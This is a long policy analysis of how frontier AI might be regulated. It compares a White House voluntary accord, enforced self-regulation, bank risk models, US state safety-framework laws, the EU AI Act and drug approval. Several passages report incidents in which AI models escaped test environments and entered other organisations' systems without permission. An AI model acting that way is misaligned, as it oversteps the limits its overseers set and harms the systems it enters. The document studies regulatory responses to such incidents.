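The most important voluntary agreement so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Donald Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which had made the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

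The accord followed a series of incidents that damaged the whole industry's standing. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got onto the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond the environments meant to contain them. These incidents did far less harm than Bhopal, but they similarly gave each company reason to worry about the next failure at a competitor.

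The September text set no deadlines. The companies agreed on them in December at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines, and the table shows them beside the four original commitments. SpaceX replaces xAI in the December list.

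| Commitment | What each company promised | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and ensure that models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
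| External auditor | Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess the controls | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing the audit |
| Board committee | Have independent directors oversee the work and receive reports from the internal teams and the auditor | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The accord leaves open the possibility of making these measures law, but it creates no legal duty, and companies face no penalty for missing a deadline. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves.

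Supporters can reasonably defend the accord as the gentle first step that responsive regulation recommends. Its early requests are easy to honour and check. The government will know by January which companies have hired an auditor, without waiting for Congress. The accord also sets up audits and board committees that a later law could make compulsory. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei stressed it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, was more satisfied and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

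The evidence on chemical accidents gives this case some support. A developer whose model breaks into another company's computers faces lawsuits, angry customers and bad publicity, so it has its own reasons to prevent another break-in. Better monitoring of test environments also costs little compared with training a frontier model. If senior managers had been paying too little attention, an internal team and a board committee could make a real difference. On the day of the signing, as Basu notes, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A committee of independent directors that hears directly from the safety staff is a sensible answer to that kind of failure.

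The same comparison suggests that the accord will be weak on precautions that are expensive and mostly benefit other people, such as delaying a model for months or giving up a profitable capability. These resemble pollution control, where Responsible Care failed. The companies will also write their own minimum standards, as chemical firms chose their own targets. Tom Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

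Outside auditors may not make up for this. They added no measurable benefit in the chemical industry, where they certified that a management system existed. Under the accord, auditors are to go further and assess whether the controls work. But they need a standard for judging that, and if a company sets its own, a weak one will be easy to pass. It is also unclear how independent the auditors will be.

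The accord's biggest weakness, though, is the lack of a credible next step after a breach. A company that fails to hire an auditor, or ignores the auditor's findings, risks some bad publicity and perhaps a tougher law later. Trump has pushed back against calls for new AI safety rules, so companies have reason to discount the risk of a tougher law. In terms of the one-shot condition, companies might have little reason to avoid even a breach that is easy to detect, because the expected sanction is close to zero. Scott would see this as a broken pyramid, with a wide gap between warnings and the next sanction.

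Baldwin and Black's objection to escalating slowly when a risk may be catastrophic also applies here, because the next failure may not be as small or as informative as most of the incidents of 2026 were.

The government could keep the accord and improve it. The easiest improvement would be to say now what will happen to a company that misses the January deadline, and to set a date by which the auditors must report. The government could also ask to see the auditors' findings, which otherwise go only to the company's own board. To go further, it would need a law to back the companies' promises, and several jurisdictions have already begun to back safety frameworks with laws.

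## Company rules that the state enforces

In *Enforced Self-Regulation*, Braithwaite (1982) proposed making a company's own rules legally binding. This was an alternative both to detailed government rules, which are slow and expensive to write, and to voluntary codes, which companies can ignore when they become inconvenient. Recent laws on frontier AI resemble the proposal, but most omit its requirement that a public authority approve the rules. The history of banking suggests that this approval matters, but also that it can fail.

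### How the scheme works

Under Braithwaite's scheme, the government compels each company to write rules that fit its own circumstances. An agency approves the rules or sends them back as too weak, and it may not approve rules below the minimum standards in legislation. Citizens' groups can comment before the agency decides. The company then sets up and pays for an independent compliance group, which does most of the inspecting. Government inspectors mainly check that the group is independent and tough enough, though they still inspect firms too small to afford such a group. Breaking the approved rules is an offence.

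The compliance director must tell the agency if managers overrule the compliance group's advice, and failing to do so is a crime. Otherwise the group's reports stay private, which is meant to keep them frank. American drug companies had raised the same concern about frankness when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made their laboratories set up internal quality units, and the FDA agreed not to ask for the units' findings routinely. Braithwaite's solution is stricter, because a company keeps its privacy only as long as it follows the group's advice.

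The table compares the scheme with similar forms of regulation. "Coregulation" is an intermediate form in which an industry association administers the rules with some government oversight.

| | Who writes the rules | Who approves them | Who looks for breaches | Who punishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary code | Firms or their association | No public authority | Firms or their association | The association, if anyone |
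| Coregulation | The association, often after negotiation | The government, to varying degrees | Mostly the association | Mostly the association |
| Enforced self-regulation | Each firm | A public agency | The firm's compliance group, which the agency audits | The firm, and the state if the firm fails to |
| Command regulation | The state | The state | Government inspectors | The state |

The main argument for the scheme is that insiders know more than government inspectors. At one Australian drug plant that Braithwaite visited, the American parent company sent three inspectors twice a year, unannounced, for more than a week each time. The health department sent one inspector for one day a year and gave notice. A quality manager at another company who suspected laboratory staff of ignoring bad test results planned to slip weak samples into the batch to see whether the staff noticed, which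 a government inspector had no legal power to do.

Rules for a single company can also be more precise. Many countries require company accounts to be "true and fair", a phrase so vague that a company on trial can always find an expert to defend its methods. A detailed rule that suited both a corner shop and a multinational bank would be impossibly long. If each company had to write its own accounting rules and publish them once the agency had agreed to them, a prosecutor would only need to show that the company had broken its own rules.

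Parts of the scheme already existed. Ayres and Braithwaite describe American coal mines, whose owners wrote their own plans for holding up the roof and submitted them to the mine safety agency. An official of the Vanhoose Coal Company went to prison for 60 days for departing from an approved plan, after a roof fall killed one miner and injured another. Approval also took less staff time than critics feared. Most plans took the agency a couple of person-days, though an unusual one could take 30, and about 90 percent of dust-control plans were simply questionnaires that the company had filled in. But Ayres and Braithwaite knew of no industry that combined privately written rules with a full system of internal enforcement, so these cases are evidence only for parts of the scheme.

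Ayres and Braithwaite also conceded that they had no satisfactory answer to the objection that a company's lawyers will spend more time on its rules than any official can, and will sometimes get the agency to approve a provision whose effect it has missed. They suspected that short, specific rules would be no easier to evade than long, general ones, but said only evidence could settle the question. Bank regulators in dozens of countries began to produce such evidence fifteen years after their book.

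### Banks that measured their own risk

Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, known as capital, so that shareholders bear the first losses. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, sets the international standard. Its first agreement, in 1988, put loans into a few broad categories, each with a fixed risk weight. The basic sum was:

**required capital = 8% × risk weight × size of loan**

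An ordinary loan to a company had a weight of 100 percent, so a bank that lent €10 million needed €800,000 of capital, however risky the borrower was. Since riskier borrowers pay higher interest, the rule gave banks a reason to prefer them.

The second agreement, Basel II, was meant to correct this. From 2007 a bank could use its own models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default within a year, and a formula turned that estimate into a risk weight. If the model reduced the weight to 60 percent, the bank needed only €480,000 of capital for the same €10 million loan. The supervisor had to approve each model. The bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years, and after approval it had to check the estimates against actual defaults once a year.

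This is close to enforced self-regulation. The state wrote the formula, but the bank supplied the most important number in it, using a method that the bank had designed and the supervisor had approved. A large bank might have more than 100 models with thousands of parameters in total, which are much harder to review than a mine's roof-support plan.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, tested whether the banks were estimating risk honestly, using Germany's central register of loans of €1.5 million or more. Of the 1,603 banks in the study, 45 adopted the new approach. These were the largest banks and made about half the loans. They moved their loans to it in stages, because supervisors could not examine every model at once and delayed those they were unhappy with. For several years, a bank's risk estimates therefore determined its required capital for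 some of its loans but not others.

Many companies borrowed from more than one of these banks. A company's chance of defaulting in the coming year doesn't depend on which bank estimates it, so the banks' estimates should have been similar. But for the same company in the same year, estimates that affected a bank's capital were typically 22 to 29 percent lower than estimates that did not (for example, 0.71 to 0.78 percent rather than 1 percent). At the median level of risk, an error of that size reduces required capital by 12.5 to 17.5 percent.

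The banks seem to have known these loans were risky, because they charged at least as much interest on them as on the other loans. The underestimates were largest where they saved the most capital: for apparently safe borrowers, where the formula is steepest, and at banks that were short of capital. They were also larger when banks were allowed to estimate more of the inputs themselves.

Behn and colleagues calculate that the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76 percent, if the formula had used actual default rates. This figure is rough and covers a period that includes a recession, when more borrowers default than usual. The comparison between banks lending to the same company is much stronger evidence, because a recession affects the borrower equally whichever bank made the loan. It is also unlikely that banks simply began with their worst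 models, because supervisors made them start with models that performed well and had plenty of data. This should have made the early estimates more accurate.

Fraud is not the best explanation either, because banks' estimates did not suddenly fall when existing loans moved to the new approach. The problem was in new lending. In 2010, estimates for loans made in the year after the reform understated the default rate by about 1 percentage point more than estimates for loans made in the year before it. A model can be accurate for the loans a bank used to make and then become misleading once the bank profits from seeking out borrowers whose risk the model underestimates. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to target it.

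The reform also changed the structure of the industry. Only the largest banks could afford the models, and those banks expanded their lending by about 9 percent relative to the others. Some of that lending may have been useful, but the study does not compare its benefits with the loss of safety. Regulators had meant to make banks hold more capital against greater risks, but they gave an advantage to the banks whose failure would do the most damage.

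The problem was smaller for the few borrowers that also had a rating from an outside agency. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks were more careful with these borrowers because a supervisor could compare the bank's estimate with the agency's rating. The sample is tiny, but the explanation is plausible. The supervisor had to approve each model and usually had nothing independent to compare it with.

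### A supervisor that banks could leave

In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the securities markets, tried a weaker arrangement. From 2004 it supervised the parent companies of the big Wall Street investment banks, but only those that volunteered. In return, the banks could use their own risk models to calculate the capital of their brokerage arms. As SEC Actions' *The Collapse of Bear Stearns And The SEC's Requests For Additional Authority* explains, SEC supervision also allowed their European operations to avoid oversight by the European Union.

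Five independent investment banks took part. By late September 2008, JPMorgan Chase had bought Bear Stearns, Lehman Brothers had gone bankrupt, Merrill Lynch had agreed to be sold to Bank of America, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had become bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve. SEC chairman Christopher Cox closed the programme, and said in the *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008) that the crisis had made it "abundantly clear that voluntary regulation does not work". Investment banks could withdraw at any time, which weakened the SEC's authority over them, and no law gave any agency the power to supervise them without their consent.

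Cox was right about the flaw, but his explanation is also convenient for the SEC. Its inspector general had just published two reports on the programme, which found, among other things, that staff had repeatedly missed warning signs at Bear Stearns, according to CBS News' *Will There be an SEC Next Year?* A stronger legal mandate does not help a supervisor who overlooks the danger. Banks also had a reason to stay in the programme, since any that left would have had to satisfy European regulators instead. The episode therefore combines a weak mandate with poor supervision, and we cannot tell from it how much damage each did. German supervisors had the legal authority that the SEC lacked, and banks still understated their risks to them.

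### American state laws on safety frameworks

Three American states have passed laws that require frontier developers to write a safety framework and follow it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) came first, becoming law on 29 September 2025 and taking effect in January 2026. New York followed in December 2025 with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The two laws originally differed a good deal, but an amendment signed in March 2026 brought New York's into line with California's, according to *The new frontier*, from IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists.

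That amendment also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to AI Law Wiki's *Nineteen States Pass AI Laws 2026* (2026).

Illinois's law, SB 315, goes a little further. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that the governor signed it on 6 July 2026 and that it is the only one of the three laws to require a yearly audit by an independent third party.

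The European Union regulates frontier developers through its AI Act and a Code of Practice, both described in the next part of this section. The table shows all four regimes as of early December 2026.

| | Who writes the framework | Who judges whether it is adequate | Maximum fine | Has anyone paid a fine? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The developer | No agency has to approve it | $1 million per violation | None publicly known |
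| New York, RAISE Act as amended | The developer | No agency has to approve it | $1 million, then $3 million | No; in force from January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The developer | No agency has to approve it; an auditor checks compliance | $1 million, then $3 million | No; in force from January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | The developer, if it follows the Code | The European Commission, but not in advance | 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No |

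The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is an example of what states require. Under the version that the state Senate passed, a company's framework must describe how it approaches ten matters, including the thresholds at which it considers a capability dangerous, the safeguards it applies above them, the security of its model weights and the risks of using models internally. The state can fine a company for failing to follow its own framework, making a materially false statement about its compliance, or not having the required audit. Only the attorney general can sue.

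These provisions make a company's promises much more serious than the voluntary ones of 2023 and 2024. A company that publishes a rule and then ignores it now breaks the law in California. Employees who report violations have legal protection. Illinois will charge the large developers for administering its law, much as Braithwaite wanted industry to pay for its own regulation.

The law requires a company to describe its approach to each danger but sets no minimum standard for that approach. A developer that sets a very high threshold for dangerous biological capabilities can follow its framework fully and still release a model that most experts would consider unsafe. A developer can also change its framework, though in California and Illinois it must publish and justify the new version within 30 days. California's law was already in force when Anthropic withdrew its pledge not to train more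 capable models without adequate safeguards, but the law gave no official the power to refuse the change.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal for federal law that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published in August 2026, separates two questions an examiner can ask: whether the developer is following its framework, and whether the framework is good enough. The Illinois audit mostly deals with the first. The auditor must say whether the company has substantially complied with the law and assess its internal controls. That is more than certifiers did in the chemical industry, but the auditor is not required to reject a weak threshold.

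American rules on oil spills are a closer precedent for the state laws than Braithwaite's full scheme. Companies had to write a plan for preventing spills, and the Environmental Protection Agency could seek penalties of $5,000 a day from a company that departed from its plan. The agency did not approve the plans and looked at them only after a spill, but Ayres and Braithwaite note that a professional engineer had to certify each plan as good engineering practice. Illinois could likewise ask its auditors to judge the plan itself, although engineering had settled standards to apply and AI safety has few.

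MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that Illinois's delay of its audit requirement until 2028 gives would-be auditors about a year and a half to build expertise. Until then, the state will have to rely largely on incident reports, whistleblowers and what developers publish.

None of the three laws includes Braithwaite's duty to report overruled advice, either. They protect employees who choose to speak up, whereas he would have prosecuted a compliance director who failed to report. An equivalent rule for frontier developers would require the head of safety to tell the state whenever executives released a model against the safety team's recommendation. The rule would cost very little, but executives might appoint someone who never recommends anything inconvenient to them, which is why Braithwaite also wanted the agency to audit the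 compliance group's independence.

### The European version

The European Union's AI Act requires a company that provides a general-purpose model with "systemic risk", roughly one capable enough to cause large-scale harm, to assess and reduce that risk. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to do so. A company that signs the safety chapter writes its own framework, gives it to the Commission's AI Office, and reports on each model before selling it in Europe. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must still show that it meets the Act's requirement. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code, but Meta did not.

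This is closer to enforced self-regulation than anything in the American states, because a public authority can find a framework inadequate. The developer does not have to wait for approval, so the judgment may come months after a model's release. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also had the power to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the European market and impose fines.

The Commission may soon use those powers. On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg reported that it planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly before the end of the month, after the companies' AI agents escaped from test environments. In October the technology news site The Next Web had reported that the Commission was asking both companies how they contain and test their models.

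The case could depend on whether the Act's exemption for some research and testing done before a model goes on the market covers these incidents. Some lawyers quoted by The Next Web think it does. If they are right, the Commission could not punish the kind of failure that has most alarmed governments, whatever the maximum fine. Otherwise, the investigations will provide the first real evidence of how a public authority judges a developer's safety practices. A formal investigation is also only an early step towards a penalty, and the companies may satisfy the Commission before it imposes one.

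### What the fines can deter

The condition for one-off breaches, G ≤ pS, compares a company's gain (G) with its expected penalty (pS) and shows how much the type of fine matters.

Suppose a developer skips a safety test that its framework requires and releases a model earlier as a result. The gain from an early release is likely to grow with the size of the company, so let it be a fraction *g* of annual revenue *R*. With a fixed fine *F*, the company complies only if

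**gR ≤ pF**, which means **R ≤ pF/g**

A fixed fine therefore deters small companies but not large ones. If skipping the test is worth 0.1 percent of annual revenue and the chance of detection is one in two, a $1 million fine deters companies with revenue of up to $500 million. The states apply their framework rules only to developers with revenue above $500 million, so on these assumptions the $1 million fine for a first violation would deter none of them. The $3 million fine for later violations would deter those with revenue of up to $1.5 billion.

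With a fine of 3 percent of turnover, the condition becomes

**gR ≤ p × 0.03R**, which means **g ≤ 0.03p**

The gain from an early release and the expected European fine are both proportional to revenue, so the fine deters large and small companies equally. In the same example, the gain is 0.1 percent of revenue and the expected fine is 1.5 percent, fifteen times as much. For a developer with revenue of $20 billion, the early release is worth $20 million. The expected American fine for a first violation is $500,000, while the expected European fine is $300 million.

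The European figure is based on the Commission imposing the maximum fine, which regulators seldom do, but even a fine of 0.2 percent of turnover would be enough in this example. The American figure is based on a single violation, though an attorney general could perhaps argue that one careless release involved several. Matching a $20 million gain at the same odds of detection would take 40 violations at $1 million each.

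A lawsuit by California's attorney general would also embarrass a company that sells itself as responsible, and the company might lose customers, employees and political goodwill worth far more than $1 million. The state laws make such embarrassment more likely by putting the company's promises on the public record. They are best seen as disclosure laws with a small fine attached, and disclosure may often be enough to restrain companies that care about their reputation. The fine itself would do little to restrain a company that had stopped caring about its reputation, or one in a race that it believed it had to win.

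The condition also leaves out an option that matters especially for self-written rules. A company that finds its framework too expensive can weaken it instead of breaking it. If the company then obeys the weaker rule, it owes no fine, fixed or proportional. This is roughly what happened with the German banks, which could hold less capital while still following the capital formula. A larger fine would help California enforce companies' promises but would not improve them. It might also make companies more cautious about what they promise, since every specific commitment would become more expensive to break.

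### Principles first, or rules?

The authority can define an adequate framework through broad principles or detailed rules. A principle might be that frontier systems should be safe and secure, while a rule might require developers to test for dangerous capabilities using a particular protocol. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues argued for principles in *From Principles to Rules* (2024), when the first laws on frontier AI were still taking shape. Rules are easier to enforce and make it clearer to companies what is required, but they can become outdated quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better but create more uncertainty and are more expensive to enforce.

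Schuett and colleagues recommended that governments begin mainly with principles, have regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers apply them, and urgently build expertise. The regime would then become more rule-based as knowledge improved. They assumed that the risks were poorly understood and changing fast, that many safety practices were new, and that developers were best placed to improve them. They also assumed that developers' incentives differed from the public interest, that regulators had limited expertise and access but could judge a company's practices better than they could write detailed rules, and that developers could cope with the uncertainty. They said a regime with more rules might be better if those assumptions fail.

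California, New York and Illinois adopted only part of this advice. They let developers decide how to manage the risks but gave no agency the job of judging the results. The European Union is closer to it, with a general duty in law, a more detailed code and an authority that can examine what companies do.

The bank evidence is most relevant to the assumption that regulators can judge practices they could not have designed. German supervisors examined the banks' models before approving them, had years of data on defaults, and could see every year which borrowers had failed to pay. They still approved models whose estimates turned out too low. An AI regulator would have less evidence, because the disasters that frameworks are meant to prevent have mostly not happened, and a forecast of a rare catastrophe is much harder to check than a forecast of bad loans.

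Behn and colleagues conclude that simpler rules, which leave the firm less discretion, may work better where misconduct is hard to detect. The later Basel III agreement kept the banks' models but limited how much they could reduce a bank's required capital. Simple rules have drawbacks too. The flat 100 percent weight of 1988 originally encouraged banks to seek out riskier borrowers. In AI, a fixed list of tests could likewise lead developers to prepare for those tests and neglect dangers that nobody thought to include.

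ARI would have a federal regulator set minimum standards for all developers and revise them regularly, without ever allowing safety margins to fall. Developers would contribute their knowledge and keep writing their own frameworks. Federal examiners would test the models as well as read the paperwork. Private auditors might later take over some compliance checks, but the government would always decide whether a framework was adequate. This looks closer to Braithwaite's original proposal than any of the state laws do, since he too wanted companies' own rules to meet a minimum set by the government.

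The government may set the wrong minimum. If it requires an ineffective test, every company will have to run it, and a ban on lowering safety margins could make officials reluctant to change the requirement. ARI allows the technical standards to relax when safety science improves, provided the public is no less safe, but developers and regulators could argue for a long time about whether that condition is met. The federal government would also need to recruit people who could earn far more at the companies they examine.

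These problems are a reason to keep the compulsory minimum short, and coal mining suggests how to choose what belongs in it. Ayres and Braithwaite would let each mine have its own roof plan, because the rock differs between mines, but they wanted a single national limit on coal dust, with no exceptions. Some requirements for AI resemble the dust limit. Every frontier developer can protect its weights to a common standard, give examiners access to its models, and report when executives overrule the safety team, however its models work. The choice of tests for a new capability is more like the roof plan, so a regulator should let developers propose their own methods.

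An AI regulator could also check developers' methods by having several developers' tests run on the same model and comparing the results. German supervisors could have made more use of this kind of comparison, since the register showed that banks disagreed about the same borrower when capital was at stake. If one company's tests consistently found less danger than the others', the regulator would know which framework to send back, provided the law allowed it to.

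## Approval before release and the power to stop a product

Under the American and European laws on safety frameworks, a developer can release a model without prior approval and be held accountable afterwards. Medicines are instead subject to approval regulation, under which a company may not sell a new drug until a public authority has judged the evidence for it. Responsive regulation would normally start with lighter measures. The main argument for starting with approval is that regulators would have no chance to escalate after some failures.

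### Harm that nobody can undo

Baldwin and Black raised this problem briefly, and Neil Gunningham and Peter Grabosky discussed it at greater length in *Smart Regulation* (1998), a book on environmental policy. In *Designing Smart Regulation*, an abridged version of the book's conclusion, Gunningham and Sinclair agree that a regulator should usually try mild measures first, with two exceptions. One is a serious risk of irreversible or catastrophic damage, because a species may be extinct or a nuclear plant may have exploded before the regulator learns how much pressure was needed. The other is a firm that the regulator has only one chance to influence, such as a small employer that inspectors rarely visit.

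The exception for catastrophes assumes that the damage is permanent, that it can happen while the regulator is still escalating, and that a tougher start would have prevented it.

Defenders of the pyramid can grant that some damage is permanent and keep the theory, but they have to count something smaller and earlier than a disaster as a failure of the milder strategies. Braithwaite describes starting low as a presumption that holds until those strategies fail, and evidence can override it. But if the only evidence that persuasion has failed is a disaster, a regulator who follows the presumption will wait for the harm it is supposed to prevent.

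Whether it can mean that depends on timing. Suppose a regulator needs *n* rounds to reach a sanction that works, and each round carries a chance *c* of irreversible harm. The chance of disaster on the way up is

**1 − (1 − c)ⁿ**

Four rounds with a 5 percent risk in each give a combined risk of about 19 percent, which no sensible regulator would accept. If the risk in each round is 0.1 percent, the combined risk is 0.4 percent, and the benefits of starting gently may well justify it. Shorter rounds also help, since a round that lasts a week exposes the public to less danger than one that lasts a year. Gunningham and Sinclair (2017), in *Smart regulation*, added the word "imminent" to their exception. This narrows the exception considerably for most industries but helps less with a new technology, where nobody may know whether the danger is imminent.

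A regulator can also arrange to escalate before the harm occurs. Gunningham and Sinclair describe how Australia phased out a family of ozone-depleting chemicals. The industry ran a voluntary scheme, but Parliament had already passed a law that would impose quotas automatically if the industry missed its targets. The targets were stricter than Australia's treaty obligations, so the quotas would start while the country still had time to meet those obligations. Gunningham and Sinclair call this margin a buffer zone. A buffer zone works when the danger builds up gradually and someone is measuring it, but an AI model may suddenly be able to do something its predecessor could not, without any warning.

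The remaining premise is that a tougher start would help, which is true only if the authority knows what to demand. Gunningham and Sinclair suggest imposing several measures at once, including a legal safety net, so that the public does not depend on any one of them. Their best example of gradual escalation comes, surprisingly, from nuclear power. After the accident at Three Mile Island, American operators set up an institute to improve safety. It spent five years pressing and shaming the operators that lagged behind before it turned to the government regulator, which could close a plant.

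The institute could afford to be patient with nuclear operators because every plant had needed a government licence before it could operate. Its patience is therefore compatible with the argument against escalating gradually when the danger is a nuclear explosion. A government can regulate one decision heavily and rely on persuasion for everything else, which is why Braithwaite and Grabosky counted drug regulators among the benign big guns in their survey.

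### How drug approval began

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company had checked the mixture's flavour but not its toxicity, and more than 100 people died, many of them children. No law required a safety test. The FDA could legally seize the product only because the company had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol when it did not.

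Congress responded in 1938 with a law that made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. A company could start selling the drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. This was a fairly mild form of approval, since a drug could go on sale without any official deciding to allow it.

Thalidomide tested that law. Companies sold the drug in dozens of countries as a sedative and a remedy for morning sickness, and around 10,000 babies were born with severe defects. The United States largely escaped because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept finding the application inadequate and asking for more evidence. In 1962 Congress replaced automatic approval with a requirement that companies get the FDA's explicit approval and show that their drugs were effective as well as safe.

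This history partly supports both sides. Congress escalated after a failure in 1937, as responsive regulation recommends, but too late for the people who had taken the elixir. The 1938 law was in place when thalidomide arrived, and one persistent official prevented a disaster by using the power to withhold approval. Other countries discovered the drug's harm only after it was on sale.

The FDA's control begins well before a drug goes on sale. A company that wants to test a drug on people must first submit its laboratory and animal results, and the agency has 30 days to stop the trial. Trials usually run in three phases. The first tests the drug's safety in a small group of volunteers. The second uses a larger group of patients to help establish the dose and look for signs of benefit. In the third, hundreds or thousands of patients take either the drug or an alternative so that researchers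 can compare the two. The FDA's own reviewers then analyse the data and aim to decide within about a year, or about eight months for urgent cases. After approval, the agency can still demand further studies or withdraw the drug.

Throughout the drug approval process, the company must produce the evidence. A drug company that discloses little cannot sell its drug, while an AI developer that discloses little under California's law on safety frameworks can still release its model.

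Requiring approval before release delays products. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the approval process in both the United States and Europe. Most of that time is spent on trials, many of which a careful company would run anyway, so the regulator causes only part of the delay. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs had fallen from about 40 a year before the 1962 law to about 16 a year after it. Critics replied that the decline had begun before the law and had also occurred in other countries.

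Officials also have a reason to approve drugs too slowly. If they approve a drug that kills people, the mistake is easy to see, but patients who die waiting for a good drug are hard to identify, and few of their families blame the agency. In the 1980s, AIDS campaigners changed this for a while by drawing public attention to those patients, and the FDA created faster approval routes for drugs that treat serious illnesses.

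A simple inequality sets out the trade. Let *q* be the share of new products that are dangerous, *s* the share of those that the tests catch, *H* the harm a dangerous product does before anyone can withdraw it, and *D* the cost of delaying one product. Approval is worth its delay when

**q × s × H > D**

Suppose one drug in fifty is dangerous, each dangerous drug would do $10 billion of harm, and the tests catch 80 percent of them. Approval then prevents $160 million of harm per drug on average, and is worthwhile if the delay costs less than that. The objection to starting low is right that irreversible harm makes *H* larger. But if *s* is close to zero, approval gives the public almost no protection even when *H* is large, and the public still bears the cost of the delay.

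### Lighter rules for promoting the same drugs

Regulation can be much lighter once a drug is on the market and its maker is promoting it to doctors. In the United States, the FDA polices promotion directly. In Britain and Sweden, the medicines authorities have delegated much of this work to the industry's trade associations, which write a code, run bodies that rule on complaints, and impose financial charges on companies that break it. The law still backs the codes, so this is closer to coregulation than to pure self-regulation. Both industry and regulators have praised the two countries as good examples of this approach.

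Zetterqvist, Merlo and Mulinari (2015), in *Complaints, Complainants, and Rulings Regarding Drug Promotion*, went through nine years of these bodies' rulings.

| 2004–2012 | Sweden | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in breach of the code | 536 | 597 |
| Breaches ranked as particularly serious | 101 | 100 |
| Complaints that began with the industry body's own monitoring | 430 | 2 |
| Average charges on companies per year | €447,000 | €765,000 |
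| Charges as a share of annual sales | 0.014 percent | 0.0051 percent |

Each country averaged more than one breach a week, mostly for misleading claims. Forty-six companies committed at least one serious breach, and seven of them committed more than ten each. Dividing the yearly charges by the yearly number of breaches gives roughly €7,500 per breach in Sweden and €11,500 in Britain. The Swedish figure is rougher because the charges cover only 2009 to 2012. Under the one-shot condition, such a charge could deter only a company that expected to gain very little from the claim.

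The monitoring figures are more worrying than the fines. The Swedish body opened 430 cases by checking advertisements itself. The British body was supposed to do the same but opened only two, relying almost entirely on complaints from rivals, doctors and others. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Researchers call for UK to adopt US-style sanctions for off-label drug promotions* (2016) describes another weakness, which is that the British body rules only on what the complainant and the company submit. The researchers wanted government investigations and better protection for whistleblowers. An earlier study, *Misleading Advertising for Antidepressants in Sweden* (Zetterqvist, 2013), suggested that lax oversight, slow procedures and low fines might explain why the Swedish system had also failed despite its monitoring.

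None of this proves that a government agency would do better. In the United States, where the FDA itself regulates promotion, whistleblowers have brought several cases about illegal marketing. Zetterqvist and colleagues had no comparable count of American breaches, and their European count could not include undetected ones.

Regulators still have good reason to control the sale of a drug more heavily than its promotion. A poisonous drug can kill people before anyone withdraws it, whereas a misleading advertisement does its damage through doctors, who may know better, and regulators can make the company correct it. So the right intensity of regulation can vary between activities within a single industry, and even within a single company.

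However, the two activities overlap. Zetterqvist and colleagues examined 40 serious breaches involving diabetes and urological drugs. In seven, companies had promoted drugs before they were licensed, and in two, they had promoted uses that the regulator had not approved. Such promotion bypasses the approval system and deserves tougher treatment than an exaggerated claim about an approved use.

For AI, this suggests requiring approval for the few activities that could cause irreversible harm and applying lighter rules to everything else. Those activities may include testing as well as release. The models that entered other organisations' systems in 2026 did so from test environments, so a rule that applied only at release would not have stopped them. Drug law covers testing by requiring a company to get the regulator's consent before it gives an unapproved drug to its first volunteer.

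### Whether AI models suit approval

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell considered the comparison with drug approval in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as government licensing that depends at least partly on a required minimum of experiments. They thought that simply copying drug approval would suit frontier AI badly, and their reasons amount to conditions that a better scheme would have to meet.

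One requirement for approval before release is that the regulator must be able to define the product. A drug is a fixed molecule, but a developer can change a model's behaviour with further training, new tools or different safeguards. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards. An agency could reasonably approve one and refuse the other, but it would then be approving the safeguards as much as the model, and would have to repeat its review whenever the safeguards changed.

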